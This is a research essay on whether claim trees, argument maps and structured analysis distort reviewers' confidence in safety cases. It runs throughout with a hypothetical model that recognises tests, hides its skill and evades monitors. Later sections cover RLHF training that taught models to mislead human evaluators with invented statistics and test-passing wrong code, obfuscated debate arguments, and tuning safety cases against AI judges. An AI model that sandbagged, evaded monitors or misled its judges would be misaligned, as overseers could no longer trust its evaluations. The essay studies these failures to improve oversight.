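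A safety case often presents the two sides differently. Suppose M recognises tests, hides its skill and then evades the monitors. The evidence for this is scattered across three branches of the Model M tree, like testimony grouped by witness. The summary, however, can present a coherent story in which the company tested the model, found nothing worrying and added monitoring as a precaution. If executives read like mock jurors, they will find the reassuring story much easier to put together.

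### When splitting improves an estimate

The best evidence in favour of decomposition comes from studies in which people estimate quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, had 280 people estimate numbers from almanacs. Some estimated each number directly, while others estimated several parts, which the researchers multiplied together. The table shows the average error as a ratio, so 1 is a perfect answer and 10 means people were typically wrong by a factor of ten.

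| Quantity | True value | Error, direct | Error, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
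| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting the question improved estimates for five of the six large numbers, where people had little idea of the answer. The median improvement was about fourfold, dividing one error ratio by the other. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as about 20-fold because they subtracted the ratios instead. In earlier studies that they reanalysed, splitting improved the estimates for all nine problems with large, uncertain answers.

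Splitting the question made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller numbers, though only the result for Argentine immigrants was clearly more than chance. One part of that calculation was the US population, so people had to start from a number in the hundreds of millions to reach one in the thousands. They found the parts no easier to estimate than the answer.

MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting a question works when the answer is hard to guess, people can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole, and their errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. Multiplying two estimates that are each 20% too high gives a result that is 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review by MacGregor, warns that multiplying parts is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

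Splitting also tended to bring people's estimates of large numbers closer together, even when those estimates were wrong. The middle half of the direct estimates for athletic shoes ran from 1 million to 100 million pairs, a range that includes the true figure of 23.4 million. After splitting, the middle half ran from roughly 56 million to 690 million. The highest figure was now about 12 times the lowest instead of 100 times, but the whole range was too high. Members of a review team who all used the same claim tree could likewise agree on a wrong answer and take their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

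The people who split the problems were nevertheless less confident. They expected 32.6% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, compared with 38.9% for people who estimated directly. Both groups were badly overconfident, since only 9.0% and 10.9% of their answers, respectively, were that close. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that the extra work reduces confidence. If so, drawing up a claim tree might make its author more cautious, but not an executive who receives the finished tree without having done that work.

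One reason to split the probability of a catastrophe into parts is that nobody has much feel for a number such as one in 10 million. It is less clear that the parts are easier to judge. To say how likely Model M is to have a harmful aim, a reviewer has to settle much of the original question, and a reviewer who is too trusting about M's aims may also be too trusting about its skill and the monitoring. Reviewers also can't check their estimates of the risk of sabotage and learn from their mistakes, as people can when they estimate how much wheat the world grows.

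### "All identified hazards have been dealt with"

Suppose the company lists 20 hazards for Model M, describes the controls for each, and concludes that it has dealt with all identified hazards. That claim can be true even if the worst hazard isn't on the list. The fault-tree experiments suggest that readers will underestimate the risk from unlisted hazards. If they behave like the mechanics, they will estimate that risk at about half of what they would if the hazards were listed.

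Adding an "other hazards" box probably won't solve this, because the car tree had both such a branch and a warning. The experiments also suggest that companies have an incentive to list fewer hazards, since a company that lists 10 may look safer than one that lists 20, even though it has done less work.

Readers are also likely to miss hazards that affect several items on the list at once. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. A case with a separate box for each cooling system could have had good evidence in every box and still left out the risk of such a fire.

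The phrase "dealt with" makes it easy to miss that the claim is a conjunction, in which all 20 sets of controls have to work. Fischhoff's results suggest that a reader who has seen 20 reassuring boxes will overestimate the chance that all the controls work, even if each hazard is assessed fairly.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. A reviewer could do this by writing down specific ways M could cause harm before opening the company's list of hazards, then scrutinizing both sets equally. The results on typical and diverse examples suggest starting with the most likely kinds of harm and covering several different ones. Professional safety assessors may already do much of this, and they might spot omissions more often than mechanics did with a car.

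## Experiments on argument maps and structured analysis

Universities teach students to draw arguments as diagrams, and intelligence agencies teach analysts to sort evidence into tables. Both expect people to reason better when claims and evidence have a fixed layout. Researchers have tested this on students and analysts, and a few have directly compared diagrams with text.

Some of these tests measure how well people reason after months of training, and others measure how well they understand or remember a single argument. A safety reviewer instead needs to be suitably doubtful after reading a case that rests on weak evidence. A student who spends a term learning to reason by drawing diagrams might still be misled by a neat diagram that someone else drew.

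### Courses in argument mapping

In a typical argument-mapping exercise, students read a short text and draw its argument as boxes and arrows. In the late 1990s, the Reason Project at the University of Melbourne built a course around such exercises. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) reports that students' skills improved by about 20% (d = 0.87), as measured by the California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the start and end of the course. There was no comparison group, so part of the gain could have come from being at university or from taking any course in reasoning.

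Van Gelder pooled 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester argument-mapping courses, many of them unpublished. The average gain was about 0.7. It was 0.85 in the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity, with plenty of homework and skilled instructors. Other meta-analyses found gains of 0.11 from a semester at university and 0.34 from critical-thinking courses in general. By subtraction, mapping adds about 0.6 to the gain from an ordinary semester and about 0.36 to the gain from an ordinary critical-thinking course.

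But the subtraction compares different students, teachers and tests. The courses with the largest gains also had the most practice and the best instructors, so the diagrams may account for only part of the gains. A better trial would randomly assign students to two courses that were alike except for the mapping. Van Gelder wrote in 2015 that nobody had run such a trial.

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, point out that most mapping studies relied on the California test, even though its two versions are not equivalent and share some questions. In studies where students also answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the effect on those questions was only about a third as large as on the California test.

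### The Princeton seminar

In their own study, Cullen and colleagues gave the LSAT questions to 105 first-year students at Princeton who took a 12-week seminar on argument mapping between 2013 and 2017, and to a comparison group of 56 other first-year students. On average, the seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, while the comparison students answered 0.5 more. The effect size was d = 0.71, which means that a randomly chosen seminar student would improve more than a randomly chosen comparison student about 69% of the time.

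Cullen and colleagues could not assign students at random. To limit self-selection, they mainly recruited comparison students who had wanted a place in the seminar but hadn't got one. The seminar students started with slightly lower scores, and low scorers tended to improve more. Adjusting for this cuts the seminar group's advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5, which is still more than chance would explain.

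Extra practice is harder to rule out. The seminar students spent at least 10 hours a week analysing arguments, or about 120 hours in all, and instructors gave each of them written feedback every week. The comparison students had no special training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues accept that they can't tell how much of the gain came from the maps. To find out, they were already running laboratory experiments in which some people learned from diagrams and others from matching prose.

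They also tested how well students understood particular arguments. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay compared essays by 15 seminar students with essays by 44 students on a philosophy lecture course. The seminar students had understood the arguments better and presented them more accurately, with an overall difference of d = 0.87. The same doubts apply, since the seminar students had chosen the seminar and had far more practice.

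### Maps, outlines and plain text

In Dwyer's (2011) doctoral thesis, *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool*, people who studied an argument as a map recalled more of its statements immediately afterwards than people who studied it as text. This held for different topics and settings, and with or without colour in the maps. Dwyer also examined comprehension and delayed recall, but in his summary he reports a benefit only for immediate recall.

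Dwyer's other comparisons suggest that the boxes and arrows may not be essential. People who turned a text into an indented outline or a map recalled more of it than people who summarised it in prose. He also ran a six-week course in critical thinking in which one group drew maps and another wrote outlines. Both groups did better on inductive reasoning than a third group that received no training. In his last study, students who took an online mapping course did better on several measures of critical thinking than students who took no course, but practice alone could explain the difference.

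Better recall could even be unhelpful if people remember a claim but not its limits. A manager might remember the claim that monitoring would catch Model M in time but forget that staff had staged only five attempts. Van Gelder's pooled studies, the Princeton seminar and Dwyer's experiments tested reasoning skill, understanding or memory, but not whether people's confidence in a conclusion matched the strength of the evidence for it.

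### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Researchers have measured confidence in tests of methods of intelligence analysis. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone using ACH draws a table with a column for each rival explanation and a row for each item of evidence, then rates how consistent each item is with each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first, however much evidence supports the others.

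Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, show that ACH can favour an explanation with little support. Suppose five items of evidence, scored from −2 to 2, get 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for explanation A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for explanation B. ACH counts only the negative scores, so it ranks B first, even though four of the five items fit A very well and only one supports B at all.

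An ACH table has one advantage over most claim trees, because the author has to write down rival explanations. But like a claim tree with calculated confidence, it divides a judgement into small parts and combines them by a rule.

### A trial with fifty analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to two groups. One group had half a day of training in ACH and then had to use it. The other group could work however it liked. All the analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. The correct probabilities were 46% for the Conda, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

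| What the analysts did | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Identified all 12 relevant items of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how informative each item was | 80% | 32% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Applied their scoring rule consistently | 4% | 44% |
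| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier ratings | 64% | 100% |

The training improved several habits that a safety reviewer would want, but it didn't make the analysts noticeably more accurate. The last two rows look unfavorable to ACH, though their figures for untrained analysts cover only the 9 and 16 whose work was clear enough to check.

Ignoring the tribes' sizes was a serious mistake in this task. The Acanda make up only 5% of the population, but if all four tribes were the same size, the 12 characteristics would make the Acanda the most likely answer, at 36% to the Conda's 33%. ACH has no step for such background information, so its users could work through all the evidence carefully and still choose the wrong tribe.

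The trial doesn't show what would happen without a table, because 16 of the 25 untrained analysts drew one unprompted. The trained analysts also didn't follow ACH closely. Only 5 of the 25 ranked the tribes by contrary evidence alone, as the method requires, and most also counted the evidence in favour. Dhami and colleagues think counting both was more sensible, since it uses all the information.

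### How confident the analysts were

Mandel and colleagues found that the probabilities the same 50 analysts gave for the four tribes, which should have added up to 100%, added up to an average of 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the untrained group. The doctors in Redelmeier and colleagues' experiments made the same kind of error. The analysts' probabilities were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points in the ACH group and 21 in the untrained group, compared with 33 for numbers picked at random. Both differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, but both favoured the untrained analysts.

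ACH did make the analysts much better at judging which items of evidence were useful. The correlation between their ratings and a mathematical measure of usefulness was 0.68, against 0.17 in the untrained group. Yet the ACH users who were best at this were no more accurate about the tribes, perhaps because ACH's way of combining the ratings discards so much of the information in them.

Simple arithmetic helped more than the training. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, which reduced the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%. However, averaging random numbers also reduces error a good deal. A safety team could do something similar by collecting independent estimates before a meeting, whatever format the case is in.

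### When the evidence is unreliable

The tribe task gave analysts exact percentages and told them that the captive had taken a truth serum, so they did not have to judge how reliable the evidence was. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used less reliable evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and randomly assigned them to use ACH or no particular method. In each of six cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check and statements from two informants, whose reliability ranged from "completely reliable" to "reliability cannot be judged".

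Before seeing any cases, participants estimated how often each kind of source would be right. Karvetski and Mandel used each person's own estimates to calculate how confident that person should be in each case. Participants' answers differed from the calculated values by about 31 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

Most of this was underconfidence. Participants' own estimates of the sources implied answers that were, on average, about 33 percentage points away from 50–50. Their actual answers were only 13 points away, after Karvetski and Mandel adjusted each pair to add up to 100%. ACH did not correct this. Its users were also slightly less consistent between pairs of cases with the same structure, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

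Participants gave weak evidence too much weight in the ACH tables. Statements from informants they judged no better than a coin toss should not have favoured either explanation, but on average these moved the scores about 32% as much as statements from a perfectly reliable source. This is close to uncertainty laundering, because participants judged the evidence worthless and then gave it a score that counted. But the ratings were very noisy, and the other group filled in no tables, so people might overrate worthless evidence just as much without a table.

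Another experiment tested the layout separately from the method. Researchers gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same evidence as text, as an ACH-style table with the explanations in columns, or as a table with the explanations in rows. People who saw the explanations in rows were less likely than those who read text to rely only on supporting evidence, but people who saw the ACH-style table were not. Layout made no difference to how people responded to the credibility of the evidence. When the credible evidence changed to favor a different explanation, 75% to 78% of those who had first chosen the better-supported explanation changed their answer in each format.

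### Mixed results for other structured methods

In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants with and without ACH training favoured questions that might clear the suspect. Neither group showed the expected bias towards guilt, so there was no such bias for ACH to correct. The ACH group also failed to apply the method properly.

Other structured techniques may work better. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* (2023) found signs that one of them improved accuracy by helping people notice critical information. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reviewed a small sample of real intelligence reports and found that those using structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes, though in some of them the key assumptions and the logic of the technique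 were unclear. Better analysts may also have been more likely to use the techniques, which could explain the broader range.

The weak results for ACH haven't ended interest in structured methods. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (May 2026) recommended that American analysts use structured techniques together with forecasting methods.

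### Safety-case diagrams compared with text

GSN became popular without much testing on readers. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) reviewed 51 studies of security cases, of which 27 used GSN, nine CAE and six text. Practitioners mostly seem to like such notations. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 17 of the 19 people interviewed had used one, and many said it helped them organise information. Four had negative views, including one who thought unnecessary detail in the notation distracted people from the argument. These opinions are useful for choosing a tool, but they don't show whether readers spot more errors.

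*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether notation influences the structure of a safety argument. The experiment concerns how people build arguments, not how much confidence readers place in them. Graydon's proposed experiment would have tested human readers, while recent work such as *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses AI models as reviewers.

Experiments on diagrams of security risks offer some indirect evidence. Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, marked risks on diagrams with either symbols or text. People understood both equally well, but those who saw symbols took 23% less time per task. In an online experiment with 61 professionals, tables of security risks were easier to understand than two kinds of diagram, and adding text labels to a diagram helped.

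Looking up a risk in a diagram is much easier than noticing that an argument doesn't work. None of these studies planted errors in a GSN or CAE diagram and in matching prose, then counted how many readers found them. They therefore provide no direct experimental support for the claim that safety-case diagrams make weaknesses easier to spot, or for the claim that the diagrams hide weaknesses.

### Holloway's five text formats

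In *Safety Case Notations*, a 2008 NASA working paper, Holloway suggested that people who prefer words to pictures might find GSN confusing, and said he was one of them. He rewrote a small GSN argument in five text formats. Part of the argument concerned a catastrophic hazard, H2. An analysis of possible faults put the probability of H2 below one in a million per year, the most the safety rules allowed.

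| Format | How the argument about H2 appears |
|---|---|
| Normal prose | A sentence explains that H2 is under control because the analysis puts its probability below the permitted limit |
| Structured prose | Full sentences label the evidence and the justification |
| Outline | Numbered, indented lines hold the claim, justification and evidence |
| Mathematical proof | One column holds statements and another holds the reason for each |
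| LISP style, after a programming language | Nested brackets hold short labels such as "H2OK" and "FTA" |

The formats don't all contain the same information. The LISP version omits the probability and the limit, so a reader would have to look them up. The proof version puts each on its own line and then shows that "H2 has been mitigated" follows from the two together, which makes the warrant easier to check. Holloway replaced "prove" with "establish" in this version because safety arguments rarely prove anything in the mathematical sense. Even so, a two-column proof might look more conclusive to some readers than the same argument in a paragraph.

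Holloway had not tested any of the formats, and none of the experiments described here used them on a safety case. Dwyer's outlines are the nearest equivalent, but they were meant to help students learn arguments rather than help reviewers find faults. Holloway expected text to become the main way of writing safety cases, with diagrams supporting it, and noted that philosophers and lawyers mostly argue in prose.

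He also explained why a fair test would be difficult. A format that is easy to write in may be hard to check, and some readers prefer pictures while others prefer words. Researchers would also have to decide whether it is worse to fail to convince people of something true or to convince them of something false. A study that measured only persuasiveness would count the second failure as a success.

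### The missing experiment

None of these studies presented the same safety argument as both a claim tree and prose while independently varying the strength of the evidence. Karvetski and Mandel came close by varying the reliability of the sources and assigning people to use ACH or no method. But they did not compare two ways of presenting one argument, or report whether ACH raised confidence more when the evidence was weaker. The experiment with 161 people varied both layout and credibility, but it used lists of evidence for two rival explanations, with no chain of claims.

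For Model M, researchers could randomly assign reviewers to four groups, two reading the case as a claim tree and two reading it as prose. In each format, one group would read about a monitoring trial with five staged attempts and the other about a trial with five thousand, with the same share caught in both. Suppose the prose readers were 60% confident when given the smaller trial and 90% confident when given the larger one. If the tree readers were 80% and 90% confident, the tree would be hiding the weakness of the smaller trial. If they were 40% and 90% confident, it would be making that weakness easier to see.

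Average confidence alone would not show whether a tree helps reviewers tell a weak trial from a strong one, because a tree that lowered confidence by 10 points in both trials would only make them more cautious.

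## Tests with AI systems as writers and judges of arguments

Language models, the AI systems that write text, make some of the missing experiments easier to run. A model can write nine explanations of the same answer within seconds, and researchers can choose questions with known answers to check whether readers' confidence was justified. Developers also use models to judge arguments, so it matters whether the models' verdicts depend on the evidence or only on the argument's form.

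### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States how likely a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were to be right. Most participants knew too little to answer the exam questions on their own, so they had to rely on the model's explanation.

In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. Readers tended to overestimate how often the exam answers were right, and they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they had more confidence in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which readers never saw, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

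In the second experiment, each answer began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For one of the models, GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Their success rate was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

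This comes close to uncertainty laundering, though the long versions also contained more reasons, which a reader might sensibly give some weight. The opening words also had a strong effect. Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability, and in those, readers' confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely. This didn't help people answer the exam questions themselves.

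### Training on human approval

Developers often train models on human ratings, usually by having a second model imitate the raters and score each answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes models more convincing without making them more correct. In the study, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after this training.

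| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from a similar task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. In the reading task, the trained model backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. In the programming task, its wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the programs often passed. Processing fluency would not have predicted that being harder to read would help wrong programs pass evaluation.

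The cause of these results is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code for the reading task cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was not given the passage, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. After they fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%.

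Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They also found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems. The evaluators' mistakes were real whatever produced the answers, so the results still show how badly readers can judge answers from a writer that has learned to sound right. But they are weak evidence that ordinary training produces such a writer.

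### AI judges that summarise instead of checking

*When does debate help a weak judge?* tested whether weaker models judge solutions in code, logic and mathematics better after reading a stronger model's criticism. Several did, including Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 as the critic. But two of the weaker judges gained nothing on some tasks. They summarised the critic's arguments instead of checking them, and made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did try to check. Letting the two sides exchange rebuttals didn't help either.

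A company that uses a model to check its safety cases could mistake a summary for a review. *LLMs as Judges* tested four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as reviewers of four published GSN cases. The cases covered a messaging server, a pump for pain medication, a lane-management system for cars and part of Baidu's self-driving software. The models read the cases as structured text, so the study didn't test how they respond to diagrams.

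The instructions followed the four stages of review in the GSN standard:

- Can a reader connect each claim to its evidence?
- Are there structural errors, such as circular arguments or claims without support?
- Is the wording complete and unambiguous?
- Are the premises strong enough for the conclusion, and which defeaters apply?

The models produced 960 reviews. In the pump case, DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the claim that "overinfusion" (too much medication) "is mitigated" had nothing beneath it, and GPT-4.1 found every duplicated label. But all four models sometimes missed unsupported claims and duplicated labels, and all four made things up. For example, Gemini reported that another claim about the pump had no support, although there was evidence directly below it.

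Reviews of structure were generally the most useful. On a scale from 1 (totally useful) to 5 (not useful), DeepSeek-R1's best average was 1.55 for structural errors and 2.7 for defeaters. One researcher gave all these ratings, without an answer key. Agreement among the models on how good the cases were was mostly no better than chance.

None of the models could judge the evidence, because they didn't have the documents that the cases cited. The researchers counted the models' complaints about those documents as a fault, since professionals would know what was in them. That seems a little harsh, because a reviewer who can't open a document shouldn't accept it. DeepSeek-R1 also objected that some test logs might not support a claim if they weren't comprehensive. This is more worrying, because anyone could write that about any test logs without reading them.

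Newer models would probably catch more of the duplicated labels, but they would still need the documents to judge the evidence. Neither study changed an argument's length, headings or citations while keeping its content fixed, so neither can show how much presentation alone would shift an AI judge's verdict.

### Obfuscated arguments

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise models on questions too hard for people. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides who is right. The debaters split a hard claim into easier ones, then pick one of those and split it again, until they reach a claim the judge can check. Proponents hoped that an honest debater could lead the judge straight to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

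Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate on physics questions with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

One of their illustrations uses prime factors, and it works with small numbers too. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 92, because the smaller of two factors can't exceed the square root. The debater therefore offers five subclaims:

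- 8,633 has no factor from 2 to 20.
- It has none from 21 to 40.
- It has none from 41 to 60.
- It has none from 61 to 80.
- It has none from 81 to 92.

The warrant is sound and the first four subclaims are true. The fifth is false, because 8,633 is 89 × 97. A calculator is enough to find this, but for a long enough number, finding a factor takes more computing power than either debater has. A quick test can still show that factors exist, so both debaters can know that one subclaim is false without knowing which.

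An argument for a false claim might have 1,000 subclaims, only one of which is false. To a judge who doesn't know which one, each subclaim is 99.9% likely to be true. A judge who checked 50 of them at random would find no error 95% of the time. An honest argument with 1,000 true subclaims would look almost the same.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain why the factors are hard to find. Their physics arguments were more troublesome. A debater makes such an argument by choosing a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then building on it. After ten such choices, if the answer is wrong, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that all ten subclaims are true, assuming they are independent. But each subclaim would sound like something an honest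 person might say.

Honest arguments in these debates were also long. Two of them had around 30 boxes each, even with less than half the tree filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a leaf to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano think that level of certainty is probably too much to ask. They conclude that people can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it.

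A safety case can end up like this without anyone being dishonest. A team might try several decompositions of the claim that Model M is safe, drop each one where a reviewer finds a flaw, and keep the one where no reviewer does. The remaining decomposition could be the soundest, or it could be the one whose flaw is hardest to find.

### Judging a claim tree one step at a time

If a whole claim tree is too large for one person, several people could each judge one step. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations as rebuttals. Judges who hadn't read the review then saw a single step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true.

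At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates and rejected the whole tree if any step fell below a cut-off. With the best settings, this method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. It judged 69% of the claims correctly, compared with 51% for rejecting everything. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, so the trees contained useful information.

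However, Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. With another reasonable choice of settings, the method accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the true ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing even the false claims.

For 8 of those 9 false claims, judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. The claim in one tree was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and Ebert's excitement that it was spreading. Nothing showed that he was excited because of the politics, and in fact he was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. This gap couldn't be pointed out in the rebuttals, which were limited to quotes from the review, because no quote can show that something is missing.

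The mistake resembles the one people made with pruned fault trees. Ought didn't test whether judges would have noticed the gap if the argument had been written as prose, or if they had seen the whole tree.

### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which nobody has to find the false subclaim. One model, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low, winning or losing in proportion to the error. The models repeat this with the chosen subclaim. In every round before the last, the bet is on whether the estimator's new probabilities fit its previous ones. Human judgement settles the last subclaim.

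In the example of the five subclaims about factors, suppose the estimator can tell that one is false but not which one. It gives each an 80% chance of being true. It also states that exactly one is false, so the main claim gets 0%. If the prover picks a range and splits it into five again, each smaller range has a 4% chance of containing the factor, so the estimator gives "no factor here" 96%. If the prover bets that 96% is too low, it gains 0.04 in 96 cases out of 100 and loses 0.96 in the other 4. On average it gains nothing, because it can't tell where the factor is either.

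Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can avoid losing to any dishonest prover with comparable computing power, as long as each claim has only a few subclaims. For an honest prover to win, it must be able to answer every subclaim that could come up, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only a small doubt about the claim they support.

They measure stability with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the claim that rests on them has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that claim, so ρ is 4.

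The same measure applies to Model M. ρ is 3 if the case needs all three leaves, by the sum-of-doubts rule, and 1 if any one leaf is enough. An argument that needs 1,000 subclaims has a ρ of 1,000, so tiny doubts about the subclaims could add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

The method can't separate true from false arguments when they are unstable, so it rejects both. This is the safer mistake, but a developer with a harmless model and a long list of necessary claims would also fail. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks quickly as the argument gets deeper. With a ρ of 3 and five levels, it is 1/729 out of a maximum of 1, which could be a weak training signal.

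A July 2026 revision of the proof corrected an error in the main theorem. The error came from how the earlier version defined stability, and it is the kind of error that Ord and colleagues warned about.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to debate under these rules and report that it didn't work. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in training, and they don't think model size fully explains it.

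Their evidence for that is thin. Both debaters started from a model with only one billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, and that model sometimes failed to give a valid probability in a baseline test without training. They also trained the estimator to match the correct answers directly, rather than through the rewards in the original rules. The experiment shows that the method doesn't work automatically, but a stronger model might do better.

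### When a polished claim tree costs almost nothing

People can take months to write a safety case. *LLMs as Judges* cites one for an air traffic control system that may exceed 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 documents. Models can now draft a safety case's claims and the links between them in minutes.

Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared assurance cases written by GPT-4o with ones written by people. They conclude that the model reproduced the content better than the structure. On a scale where 1 means identical links between claims, GPT-4o's cases scored 0.18 in one collection and 0.50 in another.

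The comparison is rough. It used only seven human GSN cases, and GPT-4o added the links in a separate step because the original data had none. The content score, as published, pairs each human box with an AI box however little they have in common, so it may mostly reflect the number of boxes. Still, a reader who only skims the diagram would miss badly chosen links between plausible boxes.

Easier drafting also changes how much a reviewer can infer from a finished case. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies with good evidence used to produce a complete, tidy case 90% of the time, and companies with poor evidence did so 30% of the time. A tidy case then had a likelihood ratio of 3, so its tidiness alone could raise a reviewer's confidence that the evidence was good from 80% to 92%. If both kinds of company can now produce a tidy case 95% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the reviewer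 should stay at 80%. A reviewer who still moves to 92% will be overconfident by 12 percentage points.

A company can also generate many versions and submit the most convincing one. Suppose each version of a bad case has a 2% chance of getting past a reviewer, independently of the others. With 100 versions, the chance that at least one would get past is 87%. To find out which one, the company could test them on an AI judge similar to the reviewer's. Like training on human approval, this selects for whatever persuades the judge.

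An author who leaves the splitting to a model may also miss out on the added caution seen in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, if the extra work is what caused it.

Reviewers can use a model too, to quickly split the company's claim in several other ways or argue for the opposite conclusion, so comparing different splits now takes little work. A model can write the boxes in the company's diagram without running any tests, so reviewers could also ask for the results of the monitoring trial before they open the diagram.

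## Audits and expert criticism of real safety cases

Few organisations publish their safety cases, so outsiders have rarely been able to check the reasoning in them. In the best-known audit, two reviewers found faults in all three cases they read. Safety engineers have also criticised the format from experience, and some of the sharpest critics helped create it. Most of this criticism is expert opinion about the people who write and read safety cases, whereas the audit examined the documents themselves.

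### Three safety cases and 45 fallacies

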